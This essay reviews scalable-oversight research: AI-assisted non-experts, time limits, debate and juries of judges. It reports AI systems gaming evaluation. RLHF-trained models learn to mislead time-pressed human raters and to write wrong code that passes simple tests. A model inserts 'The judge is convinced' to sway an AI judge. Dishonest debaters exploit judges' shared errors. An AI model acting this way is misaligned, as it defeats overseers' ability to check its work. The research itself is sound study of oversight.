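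Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, the same as people who had seen the answers, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 for people with AI advice. The best two without advice got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106 people with advice, while the worst two got 24 and 28.

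Seeing the same advice may have made people's answers more alike. It may have protected weak researchers from their own mistakes while leading strong ones to accept GPT-4's mistakes. If so, an organisation that shows an overseer the AI's answer first could lose much of the benefit of having chosen a good overseer. This is tentative, because the group had only ten people and they weren't assigned to it at random.

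Of the 116 people in the study's three groups, 16 reported professional experience in medicine and 10 in law. Neither was significantly associated with better answers, but the analysis could easily have missed an advantage because it covered all 48 questions together. Only 12 were about surgery, so a doctor who did 20 points better on those would score just five points higher overall.

### Newer models

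*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared over 420 people recruited online with GPT-5-mini. The study had no expert group, so its results can't show how much of the gap to experts anyone closed. They do show how the accuracy gap between ordinary people and a recent model varies by task. The table gives unassisted accuracy for most of the question sets.

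| Question set | Individual people | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda (detecting deception) | 77.8% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies (detecting deception) | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (detecting deception) | 43.8% | 57.8% |
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | 58.5% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY, harder questions | 51.5% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (mixed tasks) | 24.0% | 61.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard exam questions) | 9.5% | 19.3% |

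People came closest to the model on Hidden Agenda and Web of Lies. Most adults, whatever they studied, have had plenty of practice noticing when someone is lying. The gap is also small on Humanity's Last Exam, because both people and the model did badly. The QuALITY result shows how much has changed since 2022. GPT-5-mini alone scored higher on the harder questions than Bowman and colleagues' participants scored with their assistant on an ordinary selection of questions, although those participants had only five minutes.

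An organisation could still benefit from people who are right when the model is wrong, but this happened on only 8.9% of questions. If somebody always knew whether to believe the model or the people, accuracy would rise from the model's 68.9% to about 78%. When Xu and colleagues used each side's confidence to decide whose answer to accept, accuracy reached 69.3%. The model's confidence helped little because it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

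Xu and colleagues then tested two kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident. In one condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test set. People improved by 17 percentage points on questions the model answered correctly and by five points on those it got wrong, but the smaller gain was not statistically significant. As in the earlier studies, people benefited mainly by adopting the model's correct answers.

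In the other condition, the model split each question into parts, people answered the parts it was unsure of, and the model combined everything into a final answer. This raised accuracy by 25 points on QuALITY, 18 on Humanity's Last Exam and 10 on FACTS Search, but made no difference on deception. Splitting up a conversation may hide signs of a lie, such as a claim near the end that contradicts one near the beginning. The Humanity's Last Exam figure is based on only the 15 or so questions from that set in the low-confidence group.

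In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, the task is to write the requirements for a website. The non-expert user knows what the website is for, and no expert could supply that knowledge. The system breaks the project into small decisions and asks multiple-choice questions about each, such as how visitors should log in. The user can answer "don't know" or "don't care". The score is the share of the user's requirements that appear in the finished document.

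GPT-5 scored 48% when it worked from a one-sentence request, 50% after an ordinary conversation and 67% after the structured questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46%, 36% and 55% in the same three conditions. The paper's headline improvement of 54% is Gemini's relative rise from 36% to 55%. Gemini did worst after an ordinary conversation, so talking to a non-expert doesn't necessarily help unless the model asks questions they can answer.

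However, another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, simulated the "non-experts" in these comparisons. It had the full list of requirements and was told to act like someone without expertise. A real café owner who wants a website may never have thought about how long to keep customers' data, so she may have no preference to reveal. A language model, rather than an expert, also scored the documents, and even the best result left out a third of what the user wanted. The results suggest a good way to question people, but they don't show that non-experts can produce expert-level requirements.

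### A hidden text and a missing education

In both tasks in the 2022 experiment, the model has information that the person doesn't, but the QuALITY participants lacked only the time to read a story. If the question was why a character missed a party, the assistant could quote the sentence that gave the reason. The participant could search the story to confirm that the sentence was there, and could understand it as well as anyone who had read the whole story.

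One of the MMLU questions described a property deed that required the land to be divided into plots of at least two acres, each for a single family's house. The participant had to decide whether this was an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant. Quoting the deed would not have helped, because the participant already had the whole text and needed to know what the four terms meant. The assistant defined them, explaining that a negative covenant is a promise not to do something, and the participant correctly chose that answer. However, the participant had no way to check the definitions, and the assistant could have given false ones just as fluently.

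A definition may be enough when a question depends on a single term, but often it isn't. Suppose a man mows his aunt's lawn without being asked, and a month later she promises him £1,000 as thanks. She then changes her mind, and a judge with no legal training has to decide whether her nephew can enforce the promise. One debater quotes a real rule of English law, that an ordinary promise isn't binding without "consideration". The judge takes the word to mean careful thought, and rules that the promise is binding because the aunt thought about it for a week.

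The other debater explains that consideration means something of value given in exchange for the promise. The judge now understands the word, but decides that the mowing was valuable and reaches the same wrong verdict. She still needs to know that something done before the promise usually doesn't count, and that this rule has exceptions, such as when the aunt had asked him to mow the lawn and both expected her to pay. A lawyer knows these further rules exist and which facts they depend on. The lay judge doesn't know there is anything more to ask, and if the debaters disagree about an exception, she may be unable to tell who is right.

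The 2022 results fit this distinction. When Bowman and colleagues combined participants' answers, assistance closed 83% of the gap on the stories and 50% on the exam questions. But the groups were tiny and the expert standards weren't comparable, so the difference could have other causes.

The distinction also limits what we can learn about technical questions from debates about hidden stories. The judges in those experiments had enough education to understand the evidence once somebody quoted it. For a closer test of whether a truck driver can judge a dispute in category theory, researchers would give him the whole proof and see whether the debaters could teach him enough to use it.

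## Can more time make up for less expertise?

More time can make up for less expertise when judges can access all the information they need, in language they understand. It helps much less when they don't know what to look for. A truck driver can settle a dispute about a short story by reading the story, but reading a category theory proof slowly won't let him settle a dispute about it. Extra time makes a very large difference in reading tests. It has made little or no difference in experiments on judging arguments, though few of those experiments varied time alone.

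### Forty-five seconds or an hour with a story

The clearest gains from more time appear in *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), the reading test behind most of the debate experiments described so far. It uses 381 stories and articles of about 1,500 to 6,000 words. Writers read each text in full and wrote questions about it with four possible answers. Other people then answered the questions with or without a time limit. Timed readers saw the question first, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and had five more seconds to answer after the text disappeared. Untimed readers read the whole text and answered 20 questions about it in about 50 to 60 minutes.

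Pang and colleagues called a question hard if most of its five timed readers got it wrong. Half of the 6,737 questions were hard. On a sample of the hard questions, new readers without a time limit were right 89% of the time.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit of time. A question counted as hard only if no more than two of the five timed readers answered it correctly, so their accuracy on hard questions can't exceed 40%. Some questions will have counted as hard only because those five readers were unlucky. The 89% is also the accuracy of a majority vote among three readers, and a single reader would probably score lower.

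A fairer comparison uses all the questions, hard and easy. Timed readers earned 20 cents for each correct answer and averaged $1.03 for every ten questions, one of which was an attention check, so they got about five in ten right. Untimed readers, again by majority vote, got 93.5% right. They therefore seem to have scored roughly 40 percentage points higher, though some of that gain came from the voting rather than the extra time.

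Readers probably spent most of the extra time finding the right passage. Untimed readers thought that 81% of the hard questions and 74% of the easy ones needed at least a long paragraph or two of the text, but that only 26% of the hard questions needed a third of the text or more. A timed reader can search for a word, but a question about why a woman distrusts her brother may depend on a scene where the word "trust" never appears. Once readers find that scene, they need no special training to understand it.

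### Twenty minutes with a search engine

The subjects tested in *Confirmation Bias* (law, medicine and Lojban) require training. Participants in its first study spent a median of about seven minutes on each question, which the researchers suspected was too little. The second study allowed 20 minutes and web access, partly to remedy this, but accuracy again ended up just below the AI's own 75%. The two studies used different people, questions and AI models, so the comparison is rough.

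The second study also changed its rules partway through. The first 67 people had to use the full 20 minutes, so anyone who reached a conclusion early spent the rest of the time checking the AI's individual claims. The other 39 could stop when they were satisfied, and they earned a bonus for each correct answer. Among people who got no guiding questions from the AI, accuracy was 74% under both sets of rules. The comparison is rough because pay changed too, but there is no sign that requiring the full 20 minutes helped.

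Participants roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct answer between reading GPT-4's answer and finishing their own research. But three-quarters of GPT-4's answers were right, and the research also made participants more confident in the wrong ones.

Whether 20 minutes is enough depends on the question. One Lojban question was which of two options better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The options differed in one word, and GPT-4 explained that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream". Anyone with a Lojban dictionary can check both words in a couple of minutes.

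Suppose an AI tells a patient on the blood thinner warfarin to stop taking it five days before an operation. A layperson finds the same advice on several hospital websites and approves the answer after two minutes. But the patient has a mechanical heart valve, and may need another drug during those five days to prevent a clot. A surgeon would have asked about this at once. The layperson still has 18 minutes to find it out, but sees no reason to continue because the search has already confirmed the answer.

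### Judges with 90 seconds or five minutes

A judge who reads short arguments about a story might need less time than one who reads the whole story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 people 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question from QuALITY. Everyone could look at the story. In some rounds, they also saw quotations chosen to support each answer, and in others, both the quotations and a written argument for each answer.

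The arguments didn't help. People were right 63% to 70% of the time with the story alone, 72% to 74% with quotations, and 68% to 72% with quotations and arguments. (Each range covers the three ways in which the researchers had picked the wrong answer.)

Parrish and colleagues found that giving judges more time made almost no difference to their accuracy. After several people in a pilot complained that 60 seconds was too little time to read the arguments, the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds and then to 120 for some questions. The small gains were largest for people who had only the story.

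However, most judges didn't use the full 90 seconds they had. With arguments to read, the median judge answered after 57 seconds. Judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, which encouraged them to answer quickly. Counting only the time on the clock, someone who takes 57 seconds and is right 65% of the time earns about $26 an hour, while someone who takes 90 seconds and is always right earns $22. A longer limit is unlikely to help judges who earn less per hour by using it.

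Judges who took longer on average were no more accurate than the others. Accuracy seems to have depended somewhat more on who was judging than on how long they took, since people who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others, although the correlations were modest (0.15 to 0.43).

A follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave judges more time and more to read. Writers added a reply to each argument, and judges had five minutes per decision. That limit was generous, since the median judge in an untimed pilot spent 73 seconds on the first arguments and just under two minutes on the decision made with the story open. Parrish and colleagues kept only the better-performing half of the 32 pilot judges.

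Judges could decline to answer. When they answered, they were right 81% of the time with quotations alone and 78% with arguments as well, both before and after they read the replies. Parrish and colleagues then changed the rewards so that judges did best by answering only when they were at least 75% sure, and accuracy was 82% to 83% with or without arguments. None of the differences was statistically significant. These judges did better than those with 90 seconds, but this could be because they were selected more strictly.

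These results seem to conflict with the debates that Michael and colleagues ran in New York, where an opponent did help. One likely reason is that Parrish's judges could search the story themselves, so they depended less on the debaters. The writers had also prepared everything in advance, so a confused judge couldn't ask for an explanation.

Lengthening a debate may not by itself make judges much more accurate, even when they can't get tired. The judges in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) were AI models, and they were as accurate after one turn of debate as after two.

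### The price of another round

Michael and colleagues gave judges no time limit but charged them for each extra round. A judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1, and one who is certain of the correct answer scores 0, minus the charge for any extra rounds. Michael and colleagues wanted to find out how well debate works when the judge's attention is limited. With unlimited rounds, the debaters could eventually quote the entire story.

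The penalty for each extra round is small compared with what a judge can gain. If a judge's confidence matches their accuracy, their expected score before the penalty is −0.72 at 80% confidence, −0.47 at 90% and −0.29 at 95%. Going from 80% to 90% therefore offsets the penalty for five extra rounds. The score also affected only judges' places on a leaderboard, not their pay.

Even so, judges had stopped after a single round in 25% of the debates they got wrong (about six of 24). The debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's, so neither had a chance to expose a lie in these debates. In another 8% (about two debates), the judge switched sides and ended the debate before anyone could respond to the new reasoning.

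Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for one more round in both situations. If this had corrected all eight verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some judges would have stuck to the wrong answer. Judges may also have stopped after one round in many of the debates they got right, so stopping early isn't necessarily a sign of error.

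Overconfidence probably did more than the penalty for extra rounds to make judges stop early. Judges who were at least 95% sure at the end of a human debate were right only 88% of the time. A judge who reports 95% confidence expects a score of −0.29, but if she is right 88% of the time, she will average −0.58. She therefore has about twice as much to gain from further rounds as she thinks.

Extra rounds didn't make up for the lack of an opponent. Consultancies with a human adviser lasted four rounds on average, compared with 2.7 for human debates, but judges learned far less from each round: 0.01 bits instead of 0.09. (One bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) The average score in these consultancies was −1.24, so a judge would have done better to stop at once and report 50%. Without the penalty for rounds, the score would still have been close to −1, the score for reporting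 50%, even though 74% of the verdicts were correct. Judges were so confident in their wrong verdicts that these cancelled out the benefit of the right ones.

### Models trained against hurried evaluators

Time limits can do more harm when an AI system learns from people working under them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this teaches an AI to give correct answers or only ones that look correct.

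Thirty-five people judged answers to QuALITY questions, with three minutes for each. They could read the story and the AI's argument for its answer. Another ten people, all computer science or engineering students with programming experience, judged whether programs were correct, with ten minutes for each. They could write and run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs.

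| Task | Basis of the reward in training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Ratings of answers to similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | General preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False approvals rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first row's set-up, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers after RLHF, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

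The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. Those judging stories used all three minutes both times. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but their error rate still rose from 31% to 46%.

The programs show how this happened. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot had written only two or three tests per program, with simple inputs. The model learned to write wrong programs that passed every test an evaluator was likely to try. Its code also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's full set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

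A time limit can therefore cause systematic errors as well as random ones. Ten minutes is enough for a few simple tests, and training steers the model's mistakes towards whatever those tests miss. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

With an hour per program, the same students could have tried larger and stranger inputs and would probably have caught more errors. We don't know how many more, because Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' ability. Giving raters more time also isn't a complete solution. The reward in the first row of the table came from people who couldn't read the stories, though Khan and colleagues had told them to take as long as they needed. A model trained on their ratings still became better at misleading people.

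The time an evaluator needs also depends on how good the work is. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which measures how much paid remote work AI agents can do, asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes deciding whether an AI had completed a project. This was usually plenty because the work often had glaring errors. The researchers expected evaluations to take longer as the AI's work improved. A time limit that works for one model may therefore be too short for its successor.

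### Ten minutes or thirty

Few recent experiments seem to directly vary how long people have to judge AI output. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied people's time but asked them to write an essay instead of judging one.

The 393 participants imagined they were city councillors. A company had contaminated the local water and was offering to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had to use seven documents of varying relevance and reliability to decide whether to accept the offer, and explain their reasoning in an essay. They had 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot that had all the documents, either for the whole time or for only part of it. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on whether a source was trustworthy, and lost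 points for errors, invented claims and repetition.

| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People without a chatbot scored twice as high when they had twenty extra minutes. People who had one from the start did better than them under time pressure but gained only about one point from the extra time. The differences between the four groups at 30 minutes weren't statistically significant on their own, but there was strong evidence that the benefit of extra time depended on when people had the chatbot.

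Participants also rated how trustworthy each document was, which is closer to an overseer's work. With 30 minutes, people without the chatbot rated 44% of the documents correctly, compared with 34% for people who had it throughout. This suggests that extra time helps most when people use it to read the evidence themselves, which is another reason not to show overseers the AI's answer first.

Zhi and colleagues chose a task that needs no specialist knowledge, so they measured the effect of extra time on ordinary reading and reasoning. They didn't compare novices with experts.

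### How accuracy could rise with time

A simple model shows how time could close the gap between a novice and an expert on one task but not on another. Suppose a judge has to choose between two answers and starts by guessing, with 50% accuracy. Their accuracy then rises towards a ceiling of C per cent, and every h minutes they cover half of the remaining distance. After t minutes, their accuracy in per cent is

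A(t) = C − (C − 50) × 2^(−t/h).

In this invented example, the expert covers half of the remaining distance to their ceiling every 5 minutes, while the novice takes 20 minutes to do the same. Both have a ceiling of 95% for a question about a story. For a question about surgery, the expert's ceiling is 90% and the novice's is 65%.

| Time | Story: expert | Story: novice | Surgery: expert | Surgery: novice |
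|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 73% | 57% | 70% | 52% |
| 20 minutes | 92% | 73% | 88% | 58% |
| 1 hour | 95% | 89% | 90% | 63% |
| 2 hours | 95% | 94% | 90% | 65% |
| 4 hours | 95% | 95% | 90% | 65% |

On the story question, the novice needs four times as long as the expert to reach any given accuracy, but the two curves have almost met after two hours. On the surgery question, the curves level off 25 points apart. The expert is more accurate after five minutes than the novice will ever be. (A novice who spent years studying surgery would have a higher ceiling, but would no longer be a novice.)

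Testing people at a single time limit can't show how much more time would help them. The novice is right about 57% of the time after five minutes with the story and about 58% after 20 minutes on the surgery question, yet more time would add 38 points on the story and only seven on the surgery question. To measure the difference, researchers would have to test similar people at several limits and check that they use the time. Parrish and colleagues compared several limits in their pilot, but the judges in their main experiment usually finished early, so the flat results may be weak evidence about what longer thought could achieve.

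The ceiling also depends on who supplies the arguments. A debater who explains why a heart valve matters can raise a novice's ceiling for that question, but a model trained to please evaluators can lower it, possibly below 50%. Reading more of that model's arguments would then make the judge less accurate.

Judges also have to keep checking long enough to get near their ceiling, and trust in the AI can make them stop too soon. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed draft briefs that sometimes contained a wrong figure, and it could spend time looking up the correct figures. The error rate was 30%. When the reviewer knew this, it looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the experimenter told it the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure.

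The reviewer could recognise the errors, and it corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed one. With the times set in the experiment, misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to an average of 135 minutes of extra work later. A human reviewer might behave differently, but an expert who trusts an AI too much to look anything up could miss the same errors as a novice.

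## Can several ordinary judges replace one strong judge?

Several ordinary judges can replace one strong judge if each is right more often than wrong and they make different mistakes. If most of them share a mistaken belief, adding judges doesn't help and can make the verdict worse. In the main experiment with people, groups of three did slightly better than individuals. No experts judged the same debates, so we don't know how close the groups came to matching an expert.

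### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for using several judges is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose judges choose between two answers, each judge is equally likely to be right, and their errors are independent. If each is right more than 50% of the time, the majority is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. Below 50%, the majority does worse than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches zero as more judges are added.

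With seven judges, the majority is right when at least four of them are, which has probability

35p⁴(1 − p)³ + 21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷.

The first term covers the case where exactly four judges are right, and 35 is the number of ways to choose those four. The other terms cover the cases where five, six and seven are right. The table gives the majority's accuracy for three group sizes.

| Each judge's accuracy | 3 judges | 7 judges | 101 judges |
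|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 39% | 16% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% | 98% |
| 75% | 84% | 93% | almost 100% |

To match a single expert who is right 90% of the time, an organisation would need five judges who are each right 75% of the time, about 40 who are right 60% of the time, or about 160 who are right 55% of the time. Replacing an expert with people who are barely better than chance is therefore possible in theory but expensive.

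### When judges make the same mistakes

The theorem's weakest assumption is that judges err independently. Judges who read the same debate see the same misleading arguments, and people with similar backgrounds often have the same gaps in their knowledge.

Suppose seven people judge disputes about contracts. Each judge is right 75% of the time about plain contracts, but only 25% of the time about the 30% of contracts that contain a term most people misunderstand. Overall, each judge is right 60% of the time, as in the second row of the table. The majority is right about 93% of the plain contracts and 7% of the misleading ones, which makes 67% overall instead of 71%. With 101 judges, the majority gets almost every plain contract right and almost every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 70% instead of reaching 98%.

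Voting would also widen the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest detective stories that Liu and colleagues used. With seven independent judges, accuracy would rise from 72% to about 90% on the easiest story and fall from 29% to about 11% on the hardest.

### An experiment with groups of three

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and voting with 507 people recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technical topics in which the participants weren't experts, such as quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. Each question offered one true and one false statement. In a question about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research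 and then concluded they weren't viable.

Carro and colleagues asked participants about general beliefs that would probably make a false statement seem more plausible, such as the belief that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They arranged for roughly half the participants to start with the wrong belief. Participants then chose a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate and answered again. The debaters were two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Their advantage over the judges was what they already knew, since neither had a hidden text to quote from.

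Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 38 (41.3%) were right before it and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Consultancy, in which a person questions a single adviser, didn't help. Of the 80 people who did this, 41 (51.3%) were right before the conversation and 39 (48.8%) were right afterwards.

The debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group, so comparing their gains makes debate's advantage look larger than it was at the end. The debate group finished nine points ahead, with a standard error of about eight, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the debate group itself improved is stronger (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests).

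Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 51% on the question they answered before the debate. This difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that people learned about the topic and not just the answer to one question.

After collecting the data, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate but never met. The researchers counted the votes in two ways. Under simple majority voting, the statement with at least two votes won. Under weighted voting, each vote counted in proportion to the confidence the judge reported after the debate, so a judge with a confidence of 90 would outvote two judges with a confidence of 40 each, but not two with a confidence of 50 each.

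The table shows accuracy before and after the debate. For groups, the starting belief is the one that most members held.

| Starting belief about the topic | One judge | Majority of three | Weighted vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 62% → 70% | 67% → 83% | 72% → 86% |
| Wrong | 20% → 44% | 19% → 42% | 19% → 44% |
| All | 41.3% → 57.6% | 43.1% → 62.5% | 45.8% → 65.3% |

Most of the weighted groups' gain of nearly 20 points came from the debate, since the groups had done little better than individuals before it. The group members came from three experiments in which individuals were right between 54% and 63% of the time after the debate. Under the theorem, if three independent judges are each right 59% of the time, their majority is right 63% of the time, so voting added roughly the four points expected for such small groups.

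Confidence weighting improved accuracy even less. It produced the right verdict in 47 of the 72 groups, while simple majority voting did in 45. With 72 groups, the margin of error on either figure is about 11 percentage points, so the experiment can't show which method is better.

The rows for starting beliefs fit the theorem too. People who began with the right belief were usually right after the debate, and voting further raised their accuracy. People who began with the wrong belief improved a lot but were still wrong more than half the time, and voting didn't help them. These subgroups are small, and none of the changes within them was significant after correction.

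### Does it help if the judges talk to each other?

In another of the experiments, discussion didn't make judges more accurate, although it let them share what they had noticed, which a vote doesn't. Groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, while a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. About as many people switched away from the right answer (5.5%) as switched to it (4.7%), but average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

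Carro and colleagues had some reason to expect more from discussion. They cite 2018 research by Navajas and colleagues, which found that even one minute of discussion in small groups improved collective accuracy. Perhaps the judges had little to tell each other, since they had all just read the same six short speeches.

Carro and colleagues also put single participants in a chat room with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. The participants' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

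AI judges benefited less consistently from debate than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall wasn't quite statistically significant. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from the debates.

### Should confident judges count for more?

A group can do better than a simple majority vote by giving more weight to its best judges. If judges err independently and each one's accuracy p is known, the best weight for a vote is ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds that Michael and colleagues used to measure judging skill. A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who guesses gets zero. One 90% judge therefore narrowly outvotes five 60% judges who all disagree with her.

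When there is no answer key to measure judges' accuracy, their votes can be weighted by stated confidence instead, but raw confidence is a poor weight even when it matches accuracy perfectly. A judge who is right 90% of the time would get a weight of 90, and two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time would outvote her with a combined weight of 120.

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, more confident verdicts were more likely to be right. Across the people who judged alone and those who later joined a discussion, 61% of verdicts after the debate were right. This rose to 74% for verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, and 75% for those with at least 85, so even these highly confident judges were overconfident. Only 28% of verdicts reached 85, and the rest were right about 56% of the time.

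The same people's confidence would have been much less useful after consultancy, in which they talked to a single adviser. Consultancy raised their average confidence from 57 to 73, while their accuracy fell slightly, to 49%. After a debate, average confidence was 68 and accuracy was 58%. If a group combined verdicts from both conditions and weighted them by confidence, it would give extra influence to the less accurate judges.

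Confidence may also be less reliable in debates like those Liu and colleagues ran. Someone who remembers Concorde has good reason to be sure that supersonic airliners existed, whatever the debaters say. But nobody knew the culprits in the detective stories beforehand, so a judge's confidence had to come from the speeches. In most of those debates, one side also used a manipulative style, whereas Carro and colleagues didn't give their debaters such styles. If technical jargon makes judges more confident as well as more likely to agree, weighting votes by confidence gives more weight to judges misled by the jargon.

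The rewards matter too. Liu and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale and paid a 50-cent bonus for naming the real culprit, so participants could earn the bonus without thinking carefully about how sure they were. The scoring rule in the New York debates gave judges a reason to report honest probabilities, but they were still overconfident.

### Debaters who learn a judge's weaknesses

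Carro and colleagues call the exploitation of a judge's errors "judge hacking". According to their summary of *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a jury of people with different weaknesses might reduce the danger.

AI systems already try to sway judges during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on an AI judge's verdicts learned to insert comments such as "The judge is convinced" into its own case when it argued without an opponent. Adding an opponent made the judge's verdicts more reliable. With a weaker judge, adding a rebuttal after the opponent's reply raised accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge reached without a rebuttal. An extra turn of debate may therefore be an alternative to extra judges.

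A jury of judges with different weaknesses could be harder to mislead than a single judge. Suppose a dishonest debater can choose among 1,000 misleading arguments, and each judge falls for 10% of them. A single judge would fall for about 100. If seven judges have independent weaknesses, only about three of the arguments (0.27%) would mislead a majority of them.

An argument picked at random would mislead this jury only 0.27% of the time. But out of 1,000 arguments, between two and three would work on average, and the chance that at least one would work is 93%. The jury offers little protection against a debater who can find one that works. With 15 judges, the chance that any of the 1,000 arguments would mislead a majority falls to about 3%.

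These numbers depend on the judges' weaknesses being independent. If all the judges think that a vehicle's gross weight excludes its load, the debater needs only one argument that relies on this mistake, and a jury of 1,000 would be no safer than a single judge. Adding a driver would help more than adding ten mathematicians, though the other judges could still outvote the driver.

Carro and colleagues compared juries of similar judges with juries of diverse ones, but all the judges were AIs. They instructed most of them to start with either the right or the wrong general belief. After seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell slightly, from 51% to 48%, while the accuracy of seven judges from a mixture of models rose from 58% to 64%. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference. Forcing three copies of the same model to agree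 reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%.

The comparison doesn't isolate diversity, because the mixed juries were more accurate from the start and their members were also told to play people of different backgrounds. The debaters also weren't trained against these judges. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the average case, whereas Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial to account for the worst argument a debater could find.

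### Specialists who can only rule answers out

A majority vote wastes expertise when each judge understands a different part of the question. Suppose a patient's illness could be heart failure, asthma or panic disorder. If a cardiologist, a lung specialist and a psychiatrist vote on the diagnosis, the two who know less about the actual illness can outvote the one who recognises it. Asking each of them only about their own field may be better.

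*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) builds on this idea. A cardiologist may be unable to say what is wrong with a patient but can often say that it isn't a heart condition. Suppose a patient has one of four illnesses, and three specialists each rule out the one in their own field. If the fourth is anaemia, that must be the diagnosis, even though none of them is an expert in blood disorders.

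The conclusion is less certain if the specialists make mistakes. Suppose all four illnesses are equally likely at first, and each specialist gives the right yes-or-no answer 95% of the time. If the illness is anaemia, the chance that all three say no is 0.95³, or 86%. If it is one of the other three, one specialist has made a mistake and the other two haven't, which has a chance of 0.05 × 0.95², or 4.5%, for each illness. After three rejections, the probability of anaemia is therefore

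0.857 / (0.857 + 3 × 0.045) ≈ 86%.

This assumes the right illness is on the list. If the patient has an overactive thyroid, three correct rejections will lead to the wrong diagnosis.

Yin and colleagues propose a method for estimating how often an AI is right across many questions when no single person could mark its answers. It doesn't try to settle individual cases. Each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The researchers choose one of the K specialists at random and ask that person whether the answer in their field is the right one. A "yes" reveals the right answer, while a "no" rules out one option.

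With four options, 400 questions will produce about 100 answers of "yes" and 300 of "no". Suppose the AI chose an option other than the rejected one in 270 of those 300 cases, or 90%. Its accuracy isn't 90%, because it could have avoided the rejected option and still chosen another wrong one. If q is the share of cases where it avoided the rejected option, the estimate is

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2) = 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

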